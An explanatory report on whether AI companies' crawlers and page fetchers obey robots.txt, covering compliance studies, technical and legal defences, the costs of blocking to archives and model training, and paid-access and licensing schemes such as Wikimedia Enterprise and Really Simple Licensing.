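Whether AI crawlers obey robots.txt depends heavily on what they are for. The newest figures cover page fetchers, which load pages for a chatbot's users. They come from TollBit, which monitors bots and sells AI companies access to publishers' pages, so it benefits if robots.txt looks weak. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the fetchers TollBit identified reached pages that European sites had closed to them, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds*. ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher, did so on nearly half of the sites that had banned it by name.

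Southern (2026) explains in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that OpenAI does not think the bot breaks a rule when it ignores robots.txt, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity and Google say much the same about their fetchers, while Anthropic says that all its bots obey robots.txt. OpenAI's argument has some merit on server load, because one fetch uses about as much of the server's capacity as one reader's visit. But the site loses that reader's visit and any income from it, which is often why the owner wrote the ban.

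According to Digiday, TollBit reported that 30% of all scraping by AI bots in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt. The 2026 figure counts fetchers in Europe, so the two cannot be compared to judge whether compliance has improved.

In 2025, Cui and colleagues ran their own server and found ChatGPT-User fetching pages that their robots.txt file disallowed. OpenAI then still promised in its documentation that the fetcher would obey such files, but it removed the promise in December 2025. Cui and colleagues also found that commercial models could reproduce 382 of 2,622 sentences from sites that had banned the companies' crawlers. This is weaker evidence that the crawlers ignored the bans, because a company could have collected the text before the ban or found a copy elsewhere.

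*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled experiment, in which Duke University researchers changed the robots.txt of one busy university site every two weeks. The first version allowed nearly everything and served as a baseline. The researchers then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, next limited most of them to one section of the site, and finally asked all but eight bots, mainly from search engines, to fetch nothing. The table gives the share of each bot's behaviour that followed the instruction.

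| Bot | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | Fetch nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, page fetcher) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, search) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple, search) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Average over all bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

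Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as robots.txt rules get stricter. That is true of the average, which includes many obscure scrapers, but GPTBot and ClaudeBot complied fully with the total ban. The high compliance scores for crawl delays also mean little, since many bots crawl slowly anyway.

Some of the apparent violations may come from bots that had not yet read the updated robots.txt. Fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and assistants reread the file within a week, so a bot could have followed the previous version for much of each two-week period. Other violations may come from impostors using a well-known bot's name. Both effects would make the named companies look worse than they are, and eight weeks of data from one site cannot show how any of them behaves elsewhere.

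In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), Liu and colleagues traced the history of AI bans on popular sites and reported an earlier, smaller test with similar results. Seven AI bots visited their test site. The six whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt did so, and Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, did not.

Together, these studies suggest that robots.txt works well against the training crawlers of large American companies, poorly against page fetchers, and hardly at all against scrapers that hide who they are.

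### Technical defences as penalties

A site owner can also refuse to serve a crawler or make crawling more expensive. The simplest method is a rate limit, like Wikimedia's quotas, which refuses requests from any address that sends too many. A rate limit would not have stopped the flood of requests at PatronView, where the average address sent only ten in a day, fewer than a curious reader sends.

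Proof-of-work checks require a little computing time from every visitor. Anubis, a tool by the developer Xe Iaso, makes a browser complete a short challenge before it can load the page. SourceHut, which hosts open-source code, adopted it after crawlers disrupted its service. This resembles Hardin's parking meter, because a reader hardly notices one challenge, but a program that fetches a million pages may have to complete a great many.

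The charge is small, however, and the host receives none of it. If every page required one second of processor time, scrapers would need about 356 hours of computing to fetch the 1.28 million pages that PatronView served in a week. At five cents an hour, that would cost them about $18.

Such checks work mainly because many scrapers do not attempt them. PatronView's owner also uses CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs, and visitors solve only 0.24% of them. But an "alarming number" of the bots in the April flood passed Cloudflare's automatic check.

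Decoy pages hurt the offender more. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth feeds unwanted crawlers endless AI-generated pages, which waste their computing resources and make them easier to recognise next time. A company that trains on the decoys might also damage its own corpus.

Shared blocklists save each site owner from having to track hundreds of bots. Since July 2024, Cloudflare has offered all its customers, including those on its free plan, a setting that blocks known AI crawlers. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) recommends scepticism about companies' promises to obey robots.txt, because a company could obey robots.txt and still evade a block that the owner had set up only through Cloudflare.

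Under rules that Cloudflare set for 15 September 2026, sites that join its network block training crawlers and page fetchers by default on pages with advertising. PPC Land reports that customers who block training will also block crawlers that serve both training and search, such as Google's, unless they opt out. This puts pressure on Google to separate its crawlers, but a site that keeps the block could disappear from Google's results before that happens.

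Cloudflare can also punish a bot across its whole network. It keeps a list of verified bots, blocks others by default, and removes bots from the list if they abuse sites' stated preferences. A library that blocks a crawler denies it only that library's site, but losing verified status could shut the crawler out of much of Cloudflare's network, which covers a fifth of web domains. That loss would far outweigh anything the operator could gain by ignoring one small site's preferences.

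But the manor's jurors were tenants who had to live under their own bylaws, whereas Cloudflare is a company that sells protection against bots and decides which bots to trust. Site owners can choose among its settings or stop using it, and crawler operators can only negotiate with it.

### What the law punishes

American courts have so far declined to treat robots.txt as a technical measure that controls access. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring its robots.txt files under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to get round such measures when they protect copyrighted works. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains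 that a crawler needs no password or special process to get past the file and can simply ignore the request.

Ziff Davis tried again with new allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt files, but Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, refused to let it amend the claim. He did not rule that OpenAI's copying was lawful, and other claims in the case went ahead, including one that OpenAI had removed copyright notices.

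A site that uses a technical check to keep crawlers out probably has a better legal case than one that relies on robots.txt. Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells data scraped from search results, for evading SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated programs. In 2026 the court accepted that Reddit had plausibly authorised Google to protect its content, although Reddit had never approved SearchGuard specifically, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). Google's own claim against SerpApi had failed because Google did not describe its licences in enough detail. A technical check gives little legal help to a library whose catalogue or old books are out of copyright.

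Terms of use that forbid scraping are hard to enforce as a contract when a program has fetched the pages without logging in or accepting the terms. In the United States, federal copyright law also overrides state-law claims that cover the same ground. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment on that basis, and a California court dismissed claims by the social network X against the scraping company Bright Data for the same reason in May 2024.

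Trespass law fits the damage to servers better. In 2000 eBay won a court order against a company whose crawler kept copying its auction listings, on the ground that the crawler was interfering with eBay's computers. In 2003 California's highest court narrowed such claims by requiring proof of harm to the computer system itself. A library whose catalogue failed for several days could well meet that test, but it would need to know who ran the crawler in order to sue.

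European law comes closest to giving robots.txt legal force. Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works for text and data mining, which includes collecting training data, if they have lawful access to the works and the owner has not reserved that right. For online content, the reservation should be machine-readable. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled against a photographer because the website carrying his picture stated its ban in ordinary language, which the court did not think programs could read reliably in 2021.

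The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines that large could deter even a large company, and because the Commission brings the case, publishers need not each pay for a lawsuit as farmers did under the Inclosure Act 1773. But the opt-out covers the copying of works, not the strain on servers, and research organisations are allowed to ignore it.

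### What blocking costs the blocker

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, estimated how blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt affected visits to news sites. They compared 30 newspaper sites before and after each one blocked the crawlers, using sites that had not yet blocked them, or never did, as the control group. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of blocking.

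The newspapers may have lost human readers as well as bots. Households whose browsing is recorded by a research company visited them about 6.5% less, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The main fall was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Zhao and Berman's wider comparison of 500 news sites found a loss among the top 50 but no clear loss among those ranked 101 to 500, where the margin of error runs from a 9% loss to a 14% gain.

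The study suggests that chatbots mentioned the blocked newspapers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This is hard to reconcile with how quickly visits fell. Most of the bans date from 2023, when chatbots sent little traffic to news sites, and a ban cannot remove articles from a model that a company has already trained. The 7% fall is therefore decent evidence that blocking did not help large publishers, but weaker evidence that it harmed them. The study ends in May 2024, before Google introduced AI Overviews, so the effect of blocking today could be quite different.

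Small hosts that block crawlers to save their servers have less reason to worry about this trade-off, but it still matters which bots they block. A site that bans both OpenAI's search crawler and its page fetcher in robots.txt can disappear from ChatGPT's search answers without stopping the fetcher.

### Identifying the offender

Like Wikimedia, any website owner can count and refuse requests, so two of the five conditions for penalties, countable use and accepted authority, are largely met. Network-wide blocks and European fines could also provide a large enough penalty to matter. But penalties require identifying the offender, and owners do not know who most of their visitors are.

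Dartmoor's graziers have to mark their animals, but a crawler is identified only by its name, which any program can copy. Most bans work by name, so they mainly affect companies that identify their crawlers honestly. A crawler that calls itself GPTBot is barred from about a sixth of the leading sites, while one that poses as an ordinary reader keeps its access until somebody notices. The incentive to disguise crawlers therefore grows as more sites block them.

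Cryptographic signatures would make the mark much harder to forge. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the site checks the signature against a public one, so nobody without the secret key can use the name. Grimmelmann notes that a group of publishers is already adding crawler authentication to its licensing standard. Cloudflare has proposed that requests passing through other companies' tools should also carry the responsible operator's name.

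Signatures do not expose scrapers whose operators choose not to sign, so honest operators need a reason to sign, such as the higher quotas that Wikimedia gives to bots it can identify. Sites could then treat unsigned traffic with more suspicion, but human readers do not sign their requests either. In *Have You Proved You're Human Today?*, Dohe (2025), who manages digital programmes at the University of Maryland's libraries, writes that staff have almost no way to keep bots out without also limiting the library's regular users.

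## What blocking costs archives, researchers and small developers

Barriers that keep out AI companies' crawlers also keep out other programs, including many that site owners don't object to. Critics of blocking think this threatens shared knowledge more than scraping does. The public can lose access to a text if its owner closes it off, and these critics think each new limit on scraping speeds up the enclosure of the web.

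### News publishers and the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit, has saved copies of web pages since 1996. Its Wayback Machine lets anyone look up an address and see the page as it was on a past date. In 2025 news publishers began blocking the Archive's crawlers because they feared that AI companies would copy their articles from the Archive.

*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026, for Nieman Lab) counted 382 news sites whose robots.txt files banned at least one crawler associated with the Archive. Of these, 342 were local, and many belonged to five of the seven largest owners of local newspapers in the United States. Deck and Tameez had counted 241 sites in January, but part of the increase comes from checking more sites and more crawler names in May. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told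 them that it does not use one of the names on their list. A robots.txt ban is only a request, so the count measures attempts to keep the Archive out.

Some publishers have gone further. The New York Times blocks the Archive's crawlers by technical means. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that Wayback Machine searches for the Des Moines Register return only a notice of exclusion. Readers apparently can't see older copies either. The Guardian worked out its limits with the Archive, and its home and topic pages will still appear, according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

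In *Blocking the Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online, describes what the public loses when the Archive is blocked. Publishers edit and delete articles, sometimes without notice, and an archived page is often the only record of the original. EFF cites the Archive's own count that Wikipedia alone links to more than 2.6 million news articles saved there.

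Local reporters also depend on archived copies. B.J. Mendelson, who edits a newsletter in a part of New York State with little other local news, relies on old articles from papers that have closed. Karl Bode writes in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) that the sites that published his telecom reporting have deleted most of it, while the phone companies' version of events generally remains online.

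A page that disappears before anyone archives it is lost for good, whereas a server recovers as soon as the crawlers leave. Publishers can keep their own archives, and the Internet Archive is helping to train newsrooms to do so, with a target of 300 by the end of 2027. But a publisher can alter its own archive, so Fortune (2026) stresses the value of a copy held by someone else.

### The publishers' reasons and the Archive's reply

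Robert Hahn of the Guardian was less worried about the Wayback Machine than about the Internet Archive's API, its interface for programs. AI companies want well-organised databases, he said, and the API "would have been an obvious place to plug their own machines into" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping*). Publishers also object to readers using archived copies to get round paywalls. According to Macquarie University's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI* (2026), they also hope to sell their back catalogues to AI companies, which is harder if a free copy exists.

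A newspaper can ban GPTBot from its own site, but its robots.txt does not apply to archived copies on the Internet Archive's site.

Graham calls publishers' fears of AI scraping through the Archive "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). The Archive limits the rate of requests, filters traffic and responds to new scraping patterns. Its terms of use allow access only for scholarship and research. No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Wayback Machine. This is only modest reassurance, because AI companies rarely disclose where they got their data and publishers can't inspect the Archive's server logs. Still, blocking the Archive is already creating gaps in the record, while harm to publishers is only possible.

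A publisher that blocks the Archive keeps any protection it gains but bears little of the loss to historians, so its incentive resembles the herder's. In a post quoted in Nieman Lab's newsletter, J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, called the blocking "rational" for a different reason. He thinks AI scraping has broken the informal social contract that made projects like the Archive possible.

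### Who else uses crawlers

EFF argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026) that automated access has many uses besides AI. Journalists and watchdogs use it to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and shoppers use it to compare prices. A reporter checking whether a website treats customers differently may have to load and compare thousands of pages, which is hardly possible by hand. A shop with high prices has a reason to refuse a price comparison service. EFF accepts that AI crawlers can take sites offline, but objects to letting every site owner veto all these uses.

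Mike Masnick, founder of the technology blog Techdirt, accepts that a site may reasonably block crawlers that collect training data. In the Techdirt article *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), he objects to also blocking AI tools that fetch a page at a user's request. Cloudflare had set up new websites whose robots.txt banned all crawlers, asked the answer engine Perplexity about them, and received detailed answers. Cloudflare called this evasion, but Masnick saw it as fetching pages for a user. He gives an AI editing tool the sources for each article so that it can check his facts, and a ban on such fetches would make that harder.

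His distinction is fair, but the site still loses a visit, as it does with OpenAI's page fetcher. Cloudflare also accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers, which would be wrong whatever their purpose.

Many restrictions do not reflect a decision by the site's owner. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examined opt-outs from AI training on the national webs of Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Opt-outs were rare, and among the Czech and Slovak sites a dominant platform's default setting produced most of them. A developer who respects such signals gives up pages whose owners may not object to AI training.

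Researchers lose data in the same way. Noroozian and colleagues warn that measures against AI crawlers are too crude to spare scientists, web archives and museums. Both large studies of how much of the web is AI-generated used pages from Common Crawl, and any study that does so misses sites that block its crawler. *Who sets the consent signal?* found that site lists drawn from Common Crawl undercount opt-outs for the same reason.

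### The tragedy of the anticommons

The legal scholar Michael Heller described the opposite failure to overgrazing in *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998). A resource goes to waste when it has many owners and nobody can use it unless all of them agree.

Heller's example was Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. He argued that the shops were empty because too many parties had a right to block the use of each one. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, explains the kiosks differently. They were cheaper to set up, which mattered when credit was scarce, and taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged larger businesses. Sawers's objection weakens the Moscow example more than it weakens Heller's general argument that a resource can go unused when too many people can block its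 use.

Buchanan and Yoon, in *Symmetric Tragedies*, treat the two failures as mirror images, and a simple calculation shows the symmetry. Suppose a database of local news needs permission from n publishers, and each sets its own fee, p. If the fees add up to P, a share 1 – P of the possible users still find the database worth the price. Each publisher earns p(1 – P), and when all of them choose their best fee, it is:

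p = 1/(n + 1)

A single owner charges 0.5, half of the possible users pay, and the owner earns 0.25. Ten owners charge 1/11 each, so the fees add up to 0.91 and only 9% of the possible users pay. Together the ten earn 0.083, a third of what the single owner would, because an owner who raises the fee ignores the customers the other nine lose. If ten herders share a pasture where an animal's value falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the land fills up, they graze 91% of the number that would make the animals worthless. They also earn 0.083 between them.

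The calculation assumes that the user needs all ten permissions. If any one of ten similar newspapers would do, the publishers would have to compete, and one refusal would hardly matter.

Someone writing the history of Des Moines needs the Des Moines paper, whereas a model can learn general knowledge of the world from many different pages. In January, Deck and Tameez found that 241 of the 1,167 news sites in a database, about 21%, banned the Archive. Most of the bans came from one company, USA Today Co., so some towns may lose the record of their main paper while others lose nothing.

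### What models lose when developers respect opt-outs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested how blocking affects model training. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every page from sites whose robots.txt banned at least one of a list of AI crawlers in January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, on the full and reduced versions.

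The model with all the pages averaged 42.5% on ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the model with some pages left out averaged 42.8%. The apparent gain comes from a single test. On the other nine, the model with pages left out was about 0.3 points behind. Both differences are tiny. Also removing the articles of 1,158 news publishers cut roughly another 4% of the text, and the average was then 42.6%.

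News seems to matter so little partly because other sites republish it. Passages matching New York Times articles still appeared in the reduced corpus about three-quarters as often as in the full one. A publisher that blocks the Internet Archive to keep its articles out of models therefore leaves other ways for them to get in.

The reduced model did worse at recalling facts from tables and lists and at resisting false statements written to mislead it. It also answered slightly fewer questions about the content of New York Times articles, 27.5% compared with 28.9%.

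Medicine showed the clearest loss. Fan and colleagues gave a model trained only on permitted pages a final round of training, with or without the medical pages that had opted out. Including those pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on facts about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. The gain appeared only in a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, not in one trained on 90 billion. These are small differences from single models, but they fit the idea that specialised knowledge has fewer substitutes.

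The experiment probably understates the loss from blocking. Common Crawl respects robots.txt when it crawls, so pages its crawler could never fetch were missing from both versions of the corpus. Larger models may also make more use of rare sources, and more sites have opted out since January 2025.

### Whether blocking favours large companies

Masnick expects restrictions to strengthen the largest technology companies, because they can pay for access that others would lose. ProMarket (2025), which publishes work on competition policy, makes the same argument about licences and proposes a statutory or collective scheme that would offer every qualified developer the same terms. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025), a blog on academic publishing, replies that universities and nonprofits have long paid less for licences than businesses have, and that AI licences can work the same way. But nothing obliges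 sellers to offer these lower prices, and negotiating a licence takes lawyers' time even when the buyer is small.

Large companies also keep whatever they collected before the bans. This gives them less of an advantage with older text, because anyone can download Common Crawl's early snapshots. It matters more for recent pages and for material that Common Crawl never gathered.

There is some evidence that banning crawlers by name favours lesser-known developers. Early bans named the best-known companies, so they restricted OpenAI's crawlers on 25.9% of the data that BetaKit's *Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight* describes, but those of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, on only 4.9%. Such bans miss a newcomer that nobody has heard of, whereas a list of approved crawlers keeps out every program that is not on it, which is the arrangement EFF fears most.

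Open collections could help small developers. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) recommends pre-checked corpora that smaller firms could use without buying licences, and Fan and colleagues' results suggest that such a corpus could be good enough for a general model. But Noroozian and colleagues cite research finding that commercial companies handle much of the digitised public-domain literature and claim exclusive rights to use it for AI training. This is closer to enclosure than a newspaper's ban, because the copyright in those books has expired.

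### Limits that leave room for archives

Having no limits would not keep the web open either. When crawlers knock a library catalogue offline, historians lose access too. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, warns that small sites without better controls may move behind paywalls or onto closed platforms, which would shut out archives more completely than a ban on GPTBot.

The effect of a limit depends on what it restricts. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) distinguishes network-level blocks, which stop crawlers but shrink the open web, from signals that depend on crawlers' cooperation. A quota on requests falls between the two. Suppose a local paper publishes 50 articles a day and the Archive saves each one ten times to catch later edits. That takes 500 requests a day, which Wikimedia's lowest quota would allow in one hour. Such a quota would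 protect the server without hindering the Archive, but it would not stop anyone from training a model on the copies.

English manors that limited grazing on their commons also kept strangers' cattle off the land, and enclosure left cottagers with nothing if they had used the common by habit rather than by right. The Internet Archive has similarly long relied on publishers' tolerance. But under the Inclosure Act 1773, farmers' rules could not take away cottagers' common rights unless the cottagers consented. A rule against AI crawlers could protect archives and researchers in the same way, as European copyright law already does for research organisations that copy works to analyse them. The newsletter Data Leverage suggests giving certain organisations clear permission to train on Common Crawl, and asks where the line should fall between nonprofits, universities and public benefit corporations.

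An exemption needs a way to identify the crawlers that qualify. The cryptographic signatures that would let a library admit the Internet Archive would also let a company turn away its critics and competitors, which is why EFF opposes using them to build lists of approved crawlers. Requiring sites to admit certain kinds of crawler would reduce that danger, but someone would have to decide which crawlers qualify and hear appeals.

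The exempt organisation would also have to stop AI crawlers from using its copies to get around publishers' blocks, or publishers would have the same reason to refuse as they do now. The Archive could apply each publisher's rules on AI crawlers to the copies it holds. AI companies that obey robots.txt would then leave those copies alone, but the Archive would still need its rate limits for companies that don't.

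## Paid access and collective terms for crawlers

A site owner who can tell crawlers apart can admit them, refuse them or admit them on conditions, such as a fee, credit to the site or a limit on volume. Several organisations are building systems for this, and most set terms for many sites at once, because one site has little power over an AI company.

### Why one refusal achieves little

Suppose an answer engine writes an answer from three web pages. Pages A and B contain the same facts, and either one alone can supply 60% of the answer's value. Page C supplies the other 40%. The answer loses nothing if only A's publisher withdraws, but it loses 60% of its value if B's publisher withdraws too. Peyronnet makes the same point about the whole web, where one publisher contributes so little that its threat to leave is weak.

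The training experiment by Fan and colleagues also suggests that general publishers have little bargaining power, since dropping every site that had banned AI crawlers barely changed a model's average score. Specialised publishers, such as medical ones, have more.

An AI company that holds back alone mostly helps its competitors. In Peyronnet's numerical example, five patient engines each keep 69% of the value of the pages they use. If one cuts its rate to 53.7%, the best rate for the five together, its own long-run gain falls by over 6% and each rival's rises by about 20%. If all five cut to that rate, each gains about 35%.

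### Peyronnet's seven remedies

Peyronnet proposes seven remedies and matches most of them to a quantity in his model of how answer engines erode the web.

| Remedy | Who has to act | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum number of visits returned to sources | Engine | Lowers the extraction rate, e |
| Answers that leave the full data behind a link | Engine | Lowers e |
| Payment per crawl | Engine and publisher | Keeps better publishers open, which raises average quality, Q |
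| Licences priced by the flow of new content | Engine and publisher | Raises the content produced per unit of income, π, and so the rate of renewal, n |
| Payment for each source's part in an answer | Engine and publishers | Raises publishers' income |
| Collective bargaining | Publishers | Raises publishers' bargaining power |
| Terms of use with legal force | Regulator | Adds conditional access to the choice between open and closed |

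An engine could adopt the first two now without anyone else's agreement, and outsiders could check the first by comparing pages crawled with visits returned. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) reproduces Cloudflare data showing that Google crawled 2 pages for each visitor it sent to publishers in 2020, 6 in 2024 and 18 by mid-2025. The ratio needs careful interpretation because it rises both when an engine crawls more and when it sends fewer readers.

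A fee per crawl pays for access, and Peyronnet warns that it does not sort good pages from bad ones unless the engine can judge their value and refuses to overpay. A licence priced by new content pays a publisher to keep producing, but pays nothing for the archive. The effect of such licences could be modest. If they raised the content produced per unit of income by a quarter, the extraction rate at which the web collapses in Peyronnet's example would rise only from 0.738 to about 0.76.

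Paying each source for its part in an answer requires a way to divide the credit. Peyronnet suggests the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each contributor adds across every possible order of arrival. In the three-page example, whichever of pages A and B comes first adds 60 and the other adds nothing, so each earns 30. Page C always adds 40, so it earns 40. Under this rule, an engine must pay A even though it could do without that page, so it has little reason to adopt the rule unless publishers bargain together.

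As a basis for bargaining, Peyronnet points to the right that European law gives press publishers to authorise online uses of their work. An organisation holding that right for thousands of small publishers could credibly threaten to withdraw all their work. It could also charge more than the publishers would get by selling separately, since they would undercut each other. This protects small sites that would earn nothing on their own, but it raises the price for small developers as well as for Google.

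Most site owners can already block crawlers, but Peyronnet argues that making blocking cheaper could do harm. In his example, leaving the open web costs a publisher a fixed 0.3, and the best publishers leave once the engine takes 70% of a page's value. If the cost falls to 0.1, they leave at 50%, and the collapse threshold falls from 0.738 to about 0.56. Cloudflare's free blocking tools lower this cost.

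The warning is strongest if engines do not react. With the cost of blocking at 0.1, a single patient engine would do best to stop at 50%, just before the best publishers left, instead of taking 53.7% as it otherwise would. Cheap blocking would therefore make that engine behave slightly better. An engine with many rivals has less reason to hold back.

Peyronnet's way out is a third choice, in which a publisher stays open on stated terms and agreeing to them costs almost nothing.

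### Wikimedia Enterprise

The Wikimedia Foundation began selling access on stated terms in 2021 through its Wikimedia Enterprise service, with Google as the first paying customer. In January 2026, on Wikipedia's 25th anniversary, the foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. Amazon and Meta were already customers, but this had not been made public, according to *AI Giants Share Wikipedia’s Costs*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The smaller partners include the search engine Ecosia.

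Wikipedia's text is free for anyone to copy, including for profit, under a Creative Commons licence, so customers pay for how it is delivered. A free plan gives limited updates. Paying customers get daily snapshots, a live stream of edits, help from staff and a request allowance that depends on what they pay and can be unlimited. The Foundation has not disclosed the prices.

A company that declines to pay breaks no contract and can still use the free bulk files. If it scrapes instead, it faces the Foundation's quotas and blocks. The Foundation controls both the quotas and the paid service, and tighter quotas make the paid service more attractive.

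The Foundation defends the deals on grounds of cost. Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that crawlers collecting training data had sharply increased spending on hosting, memory and servers, and the Foundation asked AI developers to contribute money, use its interfaces and credit its articles. The paid feed also reduces the waste that makes crawling harmful, because a company that receives each edit as it happens has no reason to fetch millions of unchanged pages to look for new edits.

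A contract is also more secure than the gifts that came before it. Google had given the Foundation more than $10 million, but Tarkowski and Valdelli point out that it could stop giving whenever it liked. In Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Tarkowski, the think tank's strategy director, had earlier called Enterprise one of the most important innovations in openness in decades. He thinks it gives Wikimedia some control over how machines use its work.

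### The proposal for a commons levy

Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, find the same deals "uncomfortably close to enclosure". They think high-volume use should carry a "commons levy", because AI companies are turning a public good into an input for private products. But in their view, charging becomes enclosure when the terms are opaque, a few firms provide the money, and the community has no real oversight. They warn that a foundation that depends on a handful of AI companies will start to listen to whichever of them threatens to leave.

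They would cap the share of Wikimedia's budget that any one corporate client or sector could provide. They would also reserve AI income for smaller language editions, community governance and contributor support, and seek public and philanthropic money alongside it. They do not think donations alone are enough. OpenSSL, a security library used across the internet, had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations when the Heartbleed bug was discovered in 2014.

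The levy can require a company to pay more than the cap allows. Suppose the budget is 100, no client may provide more than 5, and the levy is 1 for every billion requests. A company that sends 8 billion requests owes 8 but may pay only 5. The Foundation would have to serve the last 3 billion requests for free, put the payment for them outside the budget, or refuse them. If it refused them, the cap would limit use as well as influence.

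Khattar and Kostakis do not set a rate for the levy or say who would collect it. The Foundation can charge for using its servers, but the free licence lets a company use a copy without paying, so a levy on that use would probably need a law.

The word "enclosure" is too strong for the paid-access deals so far. After an English enclosure, cottagers could no longer graze a cow, whereas anyone can still read and copy all of Wikipedia. The deals look more like taking in outsiders' cattle for money. Some villages banned or restricted that practice, which they could do because everyone could see whose cattle were on the land. Wikipedia's editors cannot check whether Amazon's fee covers the cost of serving Amazon, and Khattar and Kostakis have good reason to object to that.

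### Charging per crawl

Cloudflare's system lets other sites charge without negotiating contracts. It uses 402, a long-neglected reply code in the web's basic protocol that means "payment required". In a private test that began in July 2025, a site owner could admit a crawler free, block it or charge it one price per request across the whole site. A crawler being charged received the page if it agreed to the price, and otherwise received a 402 reply with the price. Cloudflare collected the money and passed it to the site owner. Grimmelmann describes the scheme as an experiment.

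Cloudflare can easily count crawlers' requests because they all pass through its network, and it withholds pages from companies that will not pay. But it can bill only the crawlers that identify themselves or that it detects.

A fee could stop much wasteful crawling. At one cent a page, a scraper would owe about $12,800 for as many pages as PatronView, the museum-donor database, served in a week. A company might well pay about $15,000 once for a copy of the whole site, but it would be unlikely to pay nearly that much every week for records that change slowly.

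The same fee would do little for a publisher who has lost readers to an answer engine, because the engine can pay one cent for an article and use it to answer a million questions.

### Really Simple Licensing

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard backed by a group of publishers and online platforms, covers this case by allowing a fee for each AI answer that draws on a page. At a hundredth of a cent per answer, the million questions would bring the publisher $100. Owners write their terms in a machine-readable format that extends robots.txt. According to Grimmelmann, they can also restrict where a page may be used and by whom, for example by admitting schools but not businesses. A further extension gives trusted crawlers access to encrypted pages.

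A fee per answer is much harder to track than a fee per crawl. The publisher can see the crawler's visits but not the answers that follow, so it depends on the AI company's own records or on a right to audit them. If a crawler ignores the terms, the publisher can rely on whatever block the site has set up, or it can sue the operator and face the difficulties that robots.txt has met in American courts.

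Each publisher can write its own terms, but the standard came with a nonprofit, the RSL Collective, modelled on the societies that collect royalties for songwriters. It negotiates for its members, so an AI company can make one deal instead of thousands. This addresses the problem of pages A and B. If most of the owners a developer needs have joined, it would also avoid the stacked fees that make a resource go unused when every owner charges separately.

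The new proposals may not be widely adopted. Grimmelmann recalls that publishers proposed a similar extension of robots.txt in 2006, the Automated Content Access Protocol, which few sites or search engines adopted. He thinks the new proposals have more industry support. But publishers have always been easier to recruit than crawler operators, and the scheme earns money only if AI companies accept the terms.

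### Creative Commons' signals

Creative Commons, the nonprofit that writes the licences Wikipedia uses, has moved towards firmer terms over the past year. Its first version of "CC signals" let owners express preferences, such as being credited. Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), published in May, makes credit a requirement and proposes a tool for conditional access to collections. Libraries, archives and data repositories could use it to set terms that protect their servers, with more conditions for heavy bulk users and none for public-interest uses.

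The organisation developed the plan partly because people were closing their collections. It lists publishers that recommend more restrictive licences, news sites that block bots, and the social network X, which charges for access to its programming interface. All three measures apply equally to a historian's program and an AI company's. A tool that sorted users by purpose and volume would answer much of the objection that blocking harms archives.

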